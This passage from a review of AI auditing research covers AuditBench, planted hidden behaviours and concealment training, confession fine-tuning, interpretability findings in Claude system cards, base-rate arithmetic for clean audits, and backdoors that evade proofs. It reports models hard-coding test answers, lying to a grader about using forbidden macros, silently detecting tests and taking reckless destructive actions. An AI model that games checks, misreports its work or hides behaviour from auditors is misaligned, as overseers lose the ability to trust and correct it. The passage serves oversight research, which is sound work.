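A second sparse autoencoder, trained only on r, then lists features that the reference models do not account for.

Wu and Che tested this on versions of Mistral and Qwen that they had trained to promote a fictional dessert brand, Ptolemy's theory of planetary motion or the Flying Spaghetti Monster. The planted feature ranked first in all six test runs, three for each model. It did not rank first when they tried an ordinary sparse autoencoder and a crosscoder on Mistral. An intervention based on the remainder completely stopped the promotion for every objective in both models.

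Wu and Che also found something in Qwen that they had not planted. The reference features fitted Qwen poorly, and part of what they left unexplained concerned emergency powers, media suspensions during unrest and law-and-order arguments for limiting individual rights. Steering along these unexplained features changed how often the model framed political questions in terms of law and order, but did not change 100 answers on other subjects. Wu and Che describe this as a difference from four particular models on a particular set of prompts, so it is not by itself evidence of a hidden goal. A goal that the audited model shared with all four reference models would probably not appear in the unexplained part.

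### AuditBench

AI auditors can repeat an auditing game from scratch, whereas people can play it only once because they then know the answer. Anthropic's first AI auditor solved the reward-model game in 13% of runs and tended to fixate on its early ideas. Pooling the findings of many runs raised the success rate to 42%. Anthropic had used this game to develop the auditor, so these rates may not carry over to other models.

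AuditBench is a broader test, consisting of 56 versions of Llama 3.3, a model from Meta with 70 billion weights. Each version has one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some appear in almost any conversation, such as flattering the user or becoming increasingly peppy. Others appear only in particular contexts, such as favouring Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions, giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic, or presenting programs as complete solutions when they merely contain the expected answers to the tests.

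To plant each behaviour, Sheshadri and colleagues trained some models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 invented documents reporting that the model behaved this way. Many of these models revealed the behaviour when asked, so the researchers also trained them to conceal it. The milder training used only examples of answers that did not reveal the behaviour, while the stricter one, called KTO, also penalised answers that did. Combining the two planting methods with the two concealment methods gave four versions of each behaviour.

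The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always talk to the suspect model, and in most runs it had one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to submit ten guesses, and it succeeded if another model judged any of them correct. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times on each model with each of 13 sets of tools, or 896 times per set. The table shows their overall results for individual tools.

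| Tool in addition to conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a second model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| User persona sampling, with a second model writing the prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a second model writing the prompts | 51.6% |
| Any one of these three without the second model | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated testing tool | 30.9% |
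| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools need no access to the model's activations. They helped only when a second model wrote many varied prompts, partly because the auditor used the tools poorly on its own. The auditor never tried plain text completion in two thirds of the runs where it was available.

The results for tools that read or change activations depended on how the researchers had trained the suspect model. The five tools included sparse autoencoders and *activation oracles*, which take an activation and a question about it and return an answer in words. On models trained on documents and given the milder secrecy training, these tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained on demonstrations, they made almost no difference. After the stricter secrecy training, the auditor did three to four percentage points worse with the tools.

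The type of training affected the other tools too. Averaged over all tools, the auditor succeeded on 51.3% of runs with the easiest type of model (documents and milder secrecy training) and 22.2% with the hardest (demonstrations and KTO). Text completion with a second model reached 86.6% on the easiest type, probably because a model trained on documents readily writes similar ones. On the hardest type, no tool beat plain conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

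A useful tool may not lead the auditor to the correct answer. When a model was sceptical of specific laws on AI, plain conversation exposed this in one of 16 runs. A sparse autoencoder raised that to eight by pointing the auditor to features about AI regulation, but activation oracles reached 14 and two of the prompt-based tools reached 15. For the model that was kind only to Anthropic staff, no activation-based tool helped. User persona sampling with a second model worked in 15 of 16 runs on one version, because the model wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic.

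For the programs with built-in answers, the sparse autoencoder returned features about the format of competitive programming problems, but the auditor asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour. Tools can also create false leads. Steering models towards honesty often made them confess to misbehaviour they did not have, and the auditor wasted effort on these confessions.

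Allowing ten guesses is generous, since an auditor certifying a model would have to sign a single conclusion. All 56 models had hidden behaviour, so the success rates do not measure how often an auditor would wrongly flag a clean model.

### Training a copy of the model to reveal its behaviour

An auditor with a definite suspicion can fine-tune a copy of the model on examples of the suspected behaviour and see how readily it learns. If the behaviour is already there, the copy should need less training to show it openly. In Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, the researchers make this difference visible by training only a random fraction p of the adjustable weights. They measure:

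R(p) = behaviour score after training a fraction p / behaviour score after training all of them

If an audit trains some of a model's weights to produce a behaviour, a model that already has the behaviour should score higher than one that does not. The number of weights has to be small enough that not every model learns the behaviour, but large enough that some models can learn it.

Kane and colleagues trained five pairs of small models. One model in each pair misbehaved only when its instructions said that nobody would review its answers, and the other never did. Ten attacks based on prefilling and unusual personas drew the misbehaviour from both models at similar rates. But when the researchers fine-tuned 5% of the weights on examples that did not mention review, the model with the hidden behaviour showed it more strongly than the other model in every pair. The auditor therefore does not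 have to know which context triggers the behaviour.

The method also worked on behaviour that nobody had planted. A large automated search had found prompts that made Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a public model, falsely claim to have run code, but none that made it lash out or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the adjustable weights trained, R was 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0.00 for the other two behaviours.

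Kane and colleagues then distinguished seven smaller AuditBench models from the clean model they were based on. All seven had been trained with demonstrations and KTO, the combination on which Sheshadri and colleagues' auditor did worst. The fine-tuning examples only had to be related to the hidden behaviour. For the model that was sceptical of AI laws, for example, they were answers that dismissed a developer's internal safety checks. However, the researchers had selected models that showed their behaviour clearly, and confirming a suspected behaviour is easier than discovering an unknown one. The method does not reveal the context that triggers the behaviour, and its error rates are unknown.

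Another kind of fine-tuning encourages a model to confess. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges about school subjects. In half of them, the model gave a wrong answer and admitted it when asked, and in the rest it gave a correct answer and confirmed it. None of the exchanges concerned hidden objectives.

They then gave the model long tasks with a secret second aim, such as booking only American Airlines flights even when these cost far more, and told it to keep the aim confidential. To score the interrogations, they used:

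F₁ = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of confessions that are true, and recall is the share of secret aims that the model confesses. The original model never confessed and scored 0. The fine-tuned model scored 0.98 and falsely confessed at most 1% of the time. Further questions recovered between 28% and 100% of the aim's details, depending on the task. When the instructions supplied an innocent cover story, the results stayed the same in three of four tasks.

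In these tests, the model's instructions stated the secret aim, so the model only had to report text it had been given. A model may be unable to put into words a goal that arose in training. Li and colleagues also found that the fine-tuned version, although it confessed its secret aims, completed them about as often as before.

### What developers examine before release

Anthropic's documents for its Claude models show how a developer uses these tools in practice. Much of the work consists of conversations with the model. Treutlein and colleagues tested a light version of Anthropic's routine audit on five models, three of which they had trained to sabotage the company's work. An automated tester produced about 2,100 simulated conversations per model from about 700 starting instructions, and a researcher who usually takes part in such audits reviewed the results.

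He classified all five models correctly within two hours. He was more than 97% sure of the saboteurs and gave each of the other models less than a 50% chance of being one. The automated report alone would have exposed only one saboteur. Individual conversations contained clear evidence against the other two saboteurs, but averaging over thousands of conversations hid it. None of the saboteurs had been trained to hide, and Treutlein and colleagues limit their conclusion to models that sabotage openly.

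In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the document published with the model, Anthropic also reports experimenting with activation oracles, attribution graphs and sparse autoencoder features. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe one finding from that audit. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. Text descriptions of the activations showed that the model represented the user as a native speaker of that language long before it switched. The researchers then found the probable cause in the training data, where some prompts had been translated into English but their answers had not.

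The same tool suggested that Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, reasoned about how its work would be graded without writing this down. The instructions for one training task forbade macros, a kind of programming shortcut, but the model used one and added a line stating that it had not. The tool's descriptions indicated that the model saw this line as a way to mislead the grader.

Models may also recognise tests without saying so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for this in Opus 4.6 on 16 standard evaluations. On ten of them, the descriptions suggested that the model suspected a test in more than 5% of conversations, and on seven of those it never said so. The rate in ordinary coding sessions was 4%. These figures are useful for comparison, but nobody can check them against what the model represented.

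Anthropic uses such findings to judge overall risk. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5, it reports that the model still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goal, and that interpretability analyses indicate the model is aware that they are transgressive. Anthropic nevertheless rated the alignment risk of Claude Fable 5, which the same card covers, as very low. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 repeats that rating in July and reports no new concerning properties in Opus 5.

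By September, Anthropic had raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from very low to low in the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, citing greater uncertainty after recent disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Audits are one of several kinds of evidence behind these ratings. In its April risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic (2026) also considers how people use the models, experience with earlier models and monitoring of the models' actions. Three days after publishing the report, the company clarified that it had tested one key component of the monitoring system against attacks, but not the whole system.

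*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an outside review on the forum LessWrong, concludes that some of the card's verdicts are too confident, but not that Opus 4.8 is unsafe. It argues that checks of a model's written reasoning miss whatever the model does not write down. It also objects that most of the AI evaluators belong to the same model family as the model they judge, so they may agree with it because they share its assumptions.

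### Why use an audit instead of a proof?

The strongest reason to use an interpretability audit is that it needs no specification. Researchers traced a model's language switching by starting with only a strange conversation and a way to read the model's activations.

Audits also work on networks that are too large for proofs. The AuditBench models are far larger than any network in the verification competition. Opus 4.6 was one of Anthropic's most capable models when researchers audited it.

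Finally, an audit can reveal a goal, which is more informative than a list of odd behaviours. An auditor who has only seen a model add chocolate to recipes has no reason to distrust its medical advice until they learn that it aims to please reward models and read the list of preferences it attributes to them. They then know to check what it tells people about seeing a doctor. In the reward-model game, text descriptions of activations helped AI auditors connect odd behaviours to their cause, though they did not help them find many more of those behaviours.

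AuditBench weakens the case for examining activations, since conversation with well-chosen prompts did better. But those prompts work by getting a model to show or describe its behaviour, so they would be less useful for detecting something like Mythos Preview's reasoning about its grader, which never appeared in its output. An auditor could ask the model about that reasoning afterwards, but would have to rely on the model answering honestly.

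The choice of tools also depends on what the developer allows. Reading activations requires the model's weights, and even prefilling requires more access than an ordinary chat window gives. Li and colleagues could not compare prefilling with their own method, which required fine-tuning, on the same model because Anthropic's programming interface allowed prefilling but not fine-tuning, while OpenAI's allowed fine-tuning but not prefilling.

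## What does a clean audit show?

An audit that finds nothing is like a negative medical test. How far it lowers the risk depends on how often the test detects the problem when there is one. Suppose that 5% of some group of models have a hidden behaviour, and that an audit detects 80% of these cases and wrongly flags 5% of the other models. Out of 10,000 models, 500 have a hidden behaviour and the audit misses 100 of them. It also passes 9,025 of the 9,500 models without one. A model that passes therefore has a 100 in 9,125 chance of a hidden behaviour, or 1.1%. In general:

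P(hidden behaviour | clean audit) = p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − a))

Here p is the probability before the audit, d is the detection rate and a is the false-alarm rate. If d is really 20%, the result is 4.2%, only slightly below the original 5%. If d is no higher than a, a clean audit gives no reassurance.

The false-alarm rate has little effect on this result, since even an audit with no false alarms would leave a 1.0% chance of hidden behaviour. The starting probability matters much more, and it is usually a guess. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that a supplier planted something should still put the chance at 17% after a clean audit with an 80% detection rate.

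### How many planted models does a benchmark need?

Auditors estimate d by testing their methods on model organisms. By the same arithmetic as for random tests, the lowest detection rate that a perfect score on n independent models supports at 95% confidence is:

d = 0.05^(1/n)

Detecting hidden behaviour in 30 out of 30 tests supports a detection rate of at least about 90%. A score of 24 out of 30 supports a rate of only about 64%, rather than 80%, which would leave a 1.9% chance of hidden behaviour after a clean audit. The table uses a 5% starting probability of hidden behaviour and a 5% false-alarm rate.

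| Detection rate | Chance of hidden behaviour after a clean audit | Planted models needed to demonstrate the rate, with no misses |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.2% | 2 |
| 50% | 2.7% | 5 |
| 80% | 1.1% | 14 |
| 90% | 0.55% | 29 |
| 99% | 0.06% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 0.006% | 2,995 |

Existing benchmarks are smaller than they look, because many of their models share the same hidden behaviour. AuditBench has 56 models but only 14 behaviours. An auditor who found all 14 could claim a detection rate of about 81% for new behaviours. Its best tool succeeded in 58% of runs. If that tool had a false alarm rate of 5%, a clean audit would leave a 2.3% chance that the model has a hidden behaviour.

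The calculation also assumes that the planted behaviours are a random sample of the hidden behaviours in real models. Nobody can draw such a sample, so auditors have to argue that planted behaviours are about as hard to find as real ones.

### Does it matter how researchers plant the behaviour?

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, planted three harmless quirks in language models with about a billion weights: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods. Six added the quirk after normal training, using example conversations, invented documents or pairs of better and worse answers. The seventh, which was the most realistic, added the quirk during a stage of normal training. They adjusted the training so that all models with the same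 quirk showed it about equally often, which ruled out a stronger quirk as the reason for a higher detection rate.

Detection still varied widely, and the ranking of the methods differed across quirks and between the two base models. Activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in the trained models. The researchers also made 96 "student" models, which learned a quirk by imitating the answers of a model that already had it or was instructed to show it. The rate was 16.3% for students of trained models and 5.6% for students of models trained on pairs of answers. With a 5% false alarm rate, a clean audit at these three detection rates would reduce a 5% risk to 3.2%, 4.4% and 5.0% respectively.

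One possible explanation is that the text used to plant a quirk has an unnatural style that leaves traces in the model, while a student sees only its teacher's ordinary-sounding answers. The realistic method also produced models that were hard to audit, with an average of 10.8%. The tools generally worked best when the auditor could compare the model with its original version, which a buyer may not have. Szablewski and colleagues caution that their models are small and their quirks harmless, so the exact rates may not apply to dangerous behaviour in larger models.

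Poorly made model organisms may explain some of the variation. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, point out that training a model to show one behaviour can damage its other abilities. They re-audited 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' models with the *logit lens*, which translates a model's intermediate activations into the words that match them most closely. It surfaced more quirk-related words in models that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76.

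This suggests that benchmarks with damaged models could underestimate some tools, while the results on students and realistic training suggest that benchmarks overestimate them. There may be no simple correction. Wang and colleagues also trained 163 versions of an eight-billion-weight model with biases in medical decisions, such as choosing lower doses for Asian patients. Among the models with this racial bias, a related tool, the Jacobian lens, detected more of the bias in those with better medical knowledge. Among models with a gender bias, it detected less in those that were better at conversation. These are correlations, and Wang and colleagues do not claim that the models' quality caused the differences.

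People can train or instruct models in ways that make audits less likely to succeed, so a measured detection rate may not hold against an adversary who adapts.

### Models that do not explain themselves

An interpretability tool can get credit for a discovery that the auditor could have made by asking the model. To separate what the tools contribute from what the models explain, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues controlled what the models revealed about themselves in *Pando* (2026). They trained 720 copies of a two-billion-weight model to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten listed facts. Each copy followed a secret rule that used one to four of these facts. A third of the copies learned to explain their rule truthfully, a third learned no explanation, and a third learned to give a false explanation based on other facts.

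An AI auditor saw ten of a model's decisions, usually with one more kind of information, and predicted the model's decisions in 90 other cases. The table shows the average accuracy, with a margin of error of about two percentage points.

| Information in addition to the ten decisions | Truthful models | Models without explanations | Misleading models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
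| The model's explanation | 81.8% | 76.4% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.4% | 79.7% | 78.7% |
| Gradients | 75.8% | 77.9% | 77.6% |
| Logit lens | 72.8% | 74.6% | 75.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 72.0% | 74.9% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 70.7% | 73.3% | 75.5% |

Asking the model worked best when it told the truth, but made predictions slightly worse when it did not. The only tools that helped consistently were *gradients*, which measure how much a slight change to each fact would shift the decision, and *relevance patching*, a refinement of the same idea.

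Zhong and colleagues found a likely reason in the scores that the tools gave each fact. With relevance patching, whether a fact belonged to the secret rule accounted for about 56% of the variation in the scores. With the logit lens, it accounted for about 2%, while which fact it was accounted for 47%. The logit lens scores therefore mostly reflected the content of the model's input rather than the facts used in its decision. Signals from the sparse autoencoder were no better than chance at picking out the facts in the rule.

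An AI research agent then tried 78 variations over about 25 hours, but improved on relevance patching by only one or two percentage points. The task was harder than a real audit because the auditor could not choose which decisions to see, but easier because the possible causes were ten named facts. Even so, no method did much better than 60% on rules that used four of those facts.

### Behaviour that nobody planted

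Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, tested tools on behaviour that arose in ordinary models. They collected 30 responses to each of tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations. An AI investigator looked for unexpected behaviour and edited the prompts to find its cause. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 said in 26 of 30 responses that a line of code produced random numbers from 2 to 9, when the true range was 2 to 11. The code added the variable "min" to a random number, so "max" was not the true upper limit. After the investigator renamed "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only one of 30 responses.

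Such experiments produce questions with known answers. A second AI read the original conversation and estimated the probability that a particular edit would change the behaviour. The correct answer was "yes" if the edit changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and "no" if it changed this by at most 15 points. The researchers left out edits with effects in between.

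Predictions made with activation oracles, natural language autoencoders or sparse autoencoders were no better than predictions made from the conversation alone. This held for both audited models, which had 8 billion and 27 billion weights, and for predictors from three AI developers. The researchers also had an AI system spend a night optimising the prompts and settings for each tool, but this did not improve the predictions.

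Karvonen and colleagues argue that planted behaviours are easier to find than natural ones because they often activate concepts that do not belong in the conversation. If researchers train a model to keep a word secret, an auditor can look for a concept that is active but absent from the prompt. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually in the prompt, so the auditor has to work out which part matters. The tools' output usually included both the cause and the behaviour but rarely connected them. Text descriptions of activations contained an explicit causal statement for only 0.6% of the edits that had changed the behaviour.

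The same problem affects some successful audits. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases in which researchers had used interpretability tools to find a likely cause of a strange behaviour, including Claude's unexpected switch to Russian. In all four, Claude Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour. The tools may still have helped those researchers, but these cases are weak evidence that looking inside the model was necessary.

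An important limit of the test is that anyone with access to the model could answer the questions by making the edit. The test also excluded tools that change activations, such as steering, because using them comes close to running the experiment. Auditors most need interpretability when they can't run such an experiment, for example to find out whether a model silently suspected it was being tested. Nobody can score a tool directly on those cases, so its failure on easier ones is a reason for caution.

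### Why a list of features does not show coverage

An auditor who has read every feature in a sparse autoencoder has still not examined the whole model, because the features reproduce each activation only approximately. Researchers can measure the average error, but the part left out can have an important effect even when that average is small. Suppose a trigger appears in one text in a million and changes the activation by as much as activations typically vary. An autoencoder with no feature for this trigger would explain only 0.0001 percentage points less of the total variation. Learning the feature would therefore barely reduce the average error, which is what training minimizes.

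Autoencoders also miss concepts that are more common. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model. He estimated that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. On that estimate, the company had found at most about 3% of the concepts in Sonnet.

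Testers of ordinary software can report what share of a program's lines their tests ran. A similar count would be of little use for a neural network, which typically uses most of its weights on every input. Counting features does not work either, because one feature can contribute to many behaviours, and a harmful behaviour can depend on a combination of features that look harmless individually. An auditor can list the features and conversations they examined, but cannot say what share of the model's possible behaviour they cover.

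Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, asked in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) how much of a model an auditor would need to understand to be sure that nothing deceptive remained, and whether even 99.99% would be enough. One commenter replied that someone who understood 99.9% of a model could run only that part. Another objected that existing explanations account for at most 20% to 50% of the tiny parts of models they describe.

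### Could audits become reliable?

Amodei hoped that interpretability would work like a brain scan, highly likely to find a wide range of problems, including deception and power-seeking. Anthropic's goal was to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, and he was willing to bet on a dependable scan within five to ten years. He cited rapid progress in identifying features and tracing how they interact, and an auditing game in which teams had found a planted problem. He also argued that a deceptive model's behaviour is poor evidence of its intentions. But he opposed making such scans compulsory at that stage, because it was not clear what a law should require.

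Nanda agreed that outward behaviour can mislead, but argued that internal evidence has equally serious problems. Models mix many concepts in the same neurons, the tools make errors, and auditors cannot tell what they have missed. He did not expect current research to make either approach highly reliable for AI systems far more capable than people. His rough standard for high reliability was a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe. He was less sure what large numbers of AI researchers might discover. In a later correction, he acknowledged that he had misread Amodei's essay as claiming that interpretability was the only reliable path.

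The two positions are partly compatible. An audit with 80% detection finds most problems, as Amodei hopes, but a clean result still leaves the 1.1% chance from the first example. That may be good enough to decide which models need closer examination, but not to certify a model that could cause a catastrophe.

Commenters on Nanda's post defended interpretability by arguing that companies work much harder to make commercial models sound trustworthy than researchers do with model organisms. Asking a commercial model about its goals may therefore work less well than benchmarks suggest, while its activations may remain informative. Another commenter cited probes that detected deception with 95% to 99% accuracy. Nanda replied that he would be shocked if probes gave more than 99% confidence on unfamiliar inputs in new generations of models.

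Nanda has since become more enthusiastic about probes as a practical tool. In a September 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, he recommended using a range of methods to gain confidence in a system. In December, in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025), he described how his team had moved from trying to understand models completely to using methods it could test on concrete tasks.

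The 2026 tests give no sign that audits are close to Amodei's goal. But most of the tests used models with at most eight billion weights, and better tools might find information that current ones miss.

Using several methods, as Nanda recommends, helps most when the methods fail for different reasons. If a second audit also detects 80% of hidden behaviours and its misses are unrelated to those of the first, two clean results reduce the risk from 1.1% to 0.2%. If it misses the same behaviours as the first, the risk stays above 1%. Activation oracles, sparse autoencoders and natural language autoencoders all read the same activations, so three clean results may provide little more evidence than one.

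## Can interpretability produce proofs?

Researchers have turned explanations of very small networks into proofs about their accuracy. An auditor can ignore whatever an explanation leaves out, but a proof must assume the unexplained part does as much damage as possible. Gaps in the explanation therefore weaken the guarantee.

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, developed this method. They write a program C that reads a network's weights and returns a number, and they prove once, for all possible weights, that this number never exceeds the network's true accuracy. Running C on a particular network then gives a guarantee:

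average accuracy ≥ C(weights)

A program that always returns 0 as its lower bound on accuracy gives a valid but useless guarantee. One that runs the network on every possible input gives the exact accuracy, but takes far too long for most tasks. An explanation of how the network works allows a compromise, in which the program checks fewer cases and assumes the worst about the rest. Gross and colleagues measure the length of a proof by the number of arithmetic operations the program performs.

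### Finding the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, each from a different random start, to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. There are only 16.8 million possible inputs, so they could check every one. The average accuracy was 99.92%.

Each network has a single attention head, and all 151 learned much the same mechanism. Raising a number by one multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4. If the input is 12, 40, 41 and 7, the head gives 41 about 3.4 times as much attention as 40 and almost none to the others. It then copies the numbers into the output scores in proportion to their attention, so 41 gets the highest score, and the order of the numbers has little effect.

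The *cubic* proof uses the fact that attention forms a weighted average. A mixture of different smaller numbers therefore can't push the network's output further towards a wrong answer than repeating the worst of them would. The program only has to check inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last (which directs the attention) and one other. The number of these combinations grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, however long the input is.

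*Sub-cubic* proofs avoid checking even these combinations one by one. They use the finding that the attention a number receives hardly depends on the last number, and they take the worst case for different parts of the network separately. The table shows some results, averaged over the 151 networks.

| Proof | What it uses | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | No explanation | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
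| Cubic | Attention as a weighted average | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | Also the simple attention pattern | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without a correction for shared quantities | The same | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Low-rank attention | One simple pattern in place of the full attention table, plus a bound on the remainder | 4 million | 67.5% |
| Quadratic attention | The same pattern, with a cheaper bound on the remainder | 2 million | 31.6% |

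The correction in the fourth row addresses the problem that made interval bounds loose, where two terms depend on the same number.

Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies: brute force, the cubic proof and 100 sub-cubic variants. Shorter proofs generally gave weaker guarantees. Among proofs of the same type, the guarantee was stronger for networks that matched the explanation more closely. In the clearest case, how closely they matched accounted for 41% of the variation in the guarantees.

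The reduction in computation is much larger on longer inputs. For networks that find the largest of 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2⁷⁰ times as much computation as training GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights. The cubic proof took less than two minutes and guaranteed 88.4% accuracy.

A few thousand random tests would give a tighter bound on average accuracy, at 95% confidence. But the proof has no sampling error, and it identifies inputs on which the network is certain to be right.

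### Small errors that compound

The main obstacle to shorter proofs is what Gross and colleagues call compounding structureless errors. An explanation captures the main pattern in each part of the network and leaves a small remainder that looks like noise. Suppose 10,000 such remainders each change an output by 0.01, up or down. If the directions are random, the total change is typically about 1, but in the worst case, when all the changes go the same way, it is 100. If the ratio of the worst case to the typical case grows by a factor of 100 at each layer, the worst case after three layers is a million times the typical one.

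Something similar happened in the transformers. The attention table is a product of several matrices, and one simple pattern approximates it well. But when Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. They could avoid this by multiplying the matrices out in full, but that makes the proof longer. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why the errors cancel.

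An attacker can choose the remainder to hide a behaviour. Tiny weight changes can form a backdoor in a large network, and their effects could cancel out on ordinary inputs but add up when the trigger appears. A certifier who treats the remainder as random noise might approve such a network. Assuming the worst case instead might make it impossible to approve any large network.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, reports that researchers who find a mechanism often cannot tell whether it produces the behaviour alone or is one of several that do. The review describes such problems as open challenges rather than fundamental barriers, but it also describes a clear gap between explaining a mechanism and guaranteeing safety.

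*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), a follow-up paper, extends the method to transformers with a layer of ReLU neurons, which the earlier transformers lacked. The networks it studies add numbers that wrap around like the hours on a clock. If neighbouring neurons behave almost alike, the sum over all of them is close to an integral that can be solved exactly. The possible error depends on how much neighbouring neurons differ, so a proof can bound the layer's output without running the layer on every input.

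*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs mainly as a way to score explanations found by other methods. Gross and colleagues also describe their approach as a measure of understanding and do not claim to have solved the problem of scaling interpretability to large models.

### Why an average does not rule out a trigger

A guarantee of 95.3% accuracy allows the network to give any output on about 790,000 of the 16.8 million inputs. Suppose someone tampered with one of the transformers so that it outputs 0 whenever the first three numbers are 7, 13 and 42. This backdoor affects 64 inputs and lowers average accuracy by at most 0.0004 percentage points. A five-token trigger in a language model would have a far smaller effect on average accuracy.

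If N inputs are equally likely, a guarantee on average accuracy rules out every mistake only if it is above 1 − 1/N. For the four-number task, that threshold is 99.999994%. The networks' real accuracy is lower, so no valid proof could reach it.

A proof of the fixed-form claim could tolerate some ordinary mistakes. For a set S of possible triggers, it would have to establish:

for every trigger s in S, average accuracy on inputs with s added ≥ b

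If b is above 1 − θ, no trigger in S can produce a wrong target answer on a share θ of inputs. Gross and colleagues' general method allows any formally defined score and input distribution, so it could cover this claim. But the explanation would have to stay accurate when a trigger is present, and the program would have to find the worst trigger without trying each one.

The any-form claim requires a correct answer on every input. The cubic proof nearly meets this requirement on the four-number task, because it proves the answer is right separately for each input it covers. A verifier could then run the network on the remaining 790,000 inputs. With 20 numbers, about 10³⁵ inputs would remain, which is too many to run. This approach also requires a formula for the right answer, which this task has.

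### Estimating rare outputs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that funded the work on compact proofs, now aims for estimates instead of proofs. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a plan to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe, then train the model until the estimate is acceptably small. An estimate can assume that unexplained errors are independent unless there is a reason to think otherwise. In the example with 10,000 remainders, the estimated total would be about 1, whereas a proof has to allow for 100.

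Wu and Hilton (2024) tested this idea on transformers with one, two and four layers in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They generated random inputs of a specified kind, such as strings of Python code, and estimated how often the model would choose a particular next token. The true probabilities, which they measured with 4.3 billion runs, lay between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method could use only 65,536 runs, too few for ordinary sampling to produce most of these tokens even once.

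*Importance sampling* draws inputs that are more likely to produce the rare output and corrects for the bias. If p(x) is the normal probability of input x and q(x) is its probability in the biased sample, then:

P(rare output) = average over the biased sample of (p(x) / q(x)) × (1 if x produces the output, otherwise 0)

Suppose a model produces a certain output only after a certain word, which appears in one prompt in a million. An auditor who puts the word in half of the test prompts counts each occurrence of the output as two millionths, to correct for using the word more often. The output occurs in half of the test prompts, so the average is one in a million, which is the true rate.

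*Activation extrapolation* can estimate the probability of a rare output without finding an input that produces it. Wu and Hilton's main version collects activations from ordinary inputs, splits each into two uncorrelated parts, and combines every first part with every second part as if the two were independent. This turns 65,536 activations into 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the rare token.

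Both approaches beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling was more accurate. But importance sampling works only if the search finds inputs that produce the output, which can be infeasible. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash. Nobody can find an input with a chosen hash, but the hash's probability is easy to estimate by treating the outputs as random.

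The hash example also shows why an accurate low estimate may not be enough for certification. A random input may be very unlikely to activate a backdoor, but someone with its secret key can activate it at will. Wu and Hilton therefore suggest testing for deception with a distribution wide enough to include every input the model might receive in use. They would also define catastrophe so strictly that a model could not cause one by accident. Even a tiny probability would then be a warning, but the estimator would have to distinguish it from zero, and a five-token trigger with a probability of 10⁻²⁵ is far rarer than anything in their tests.

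Auditors would also need to define the catastrophe formally. Wu and Hilton note that the definition can include another model's judgement, for example that a piece of code contains bugs, but the auditor then depends on that model. Wu and Hilton's experiments covered only single tokens.

### Later results on rare outputs

A new comparison is less favourable to importance sampling. Wu and Hilton had adjusted every method's estimates using the true probabilities, partly because their scoring formula could not handle estimates of zero. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) object that an auditor would not know the true probabilities. They devised a score that works without this adjustment and found that importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens. Activation extrapolation avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, especially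 for those tokens.

Parulekar and Liu also propose estimating the probability of the rare output in stages. Their estimator starts with typical activations, keeps those closest to producing the chosen token, and generates new variations of them. It repeats this until some activations produce the token, then multiplies the fractions that passed each stage. If one in ten passes at each of nine stages, the estimate is one in a billion.

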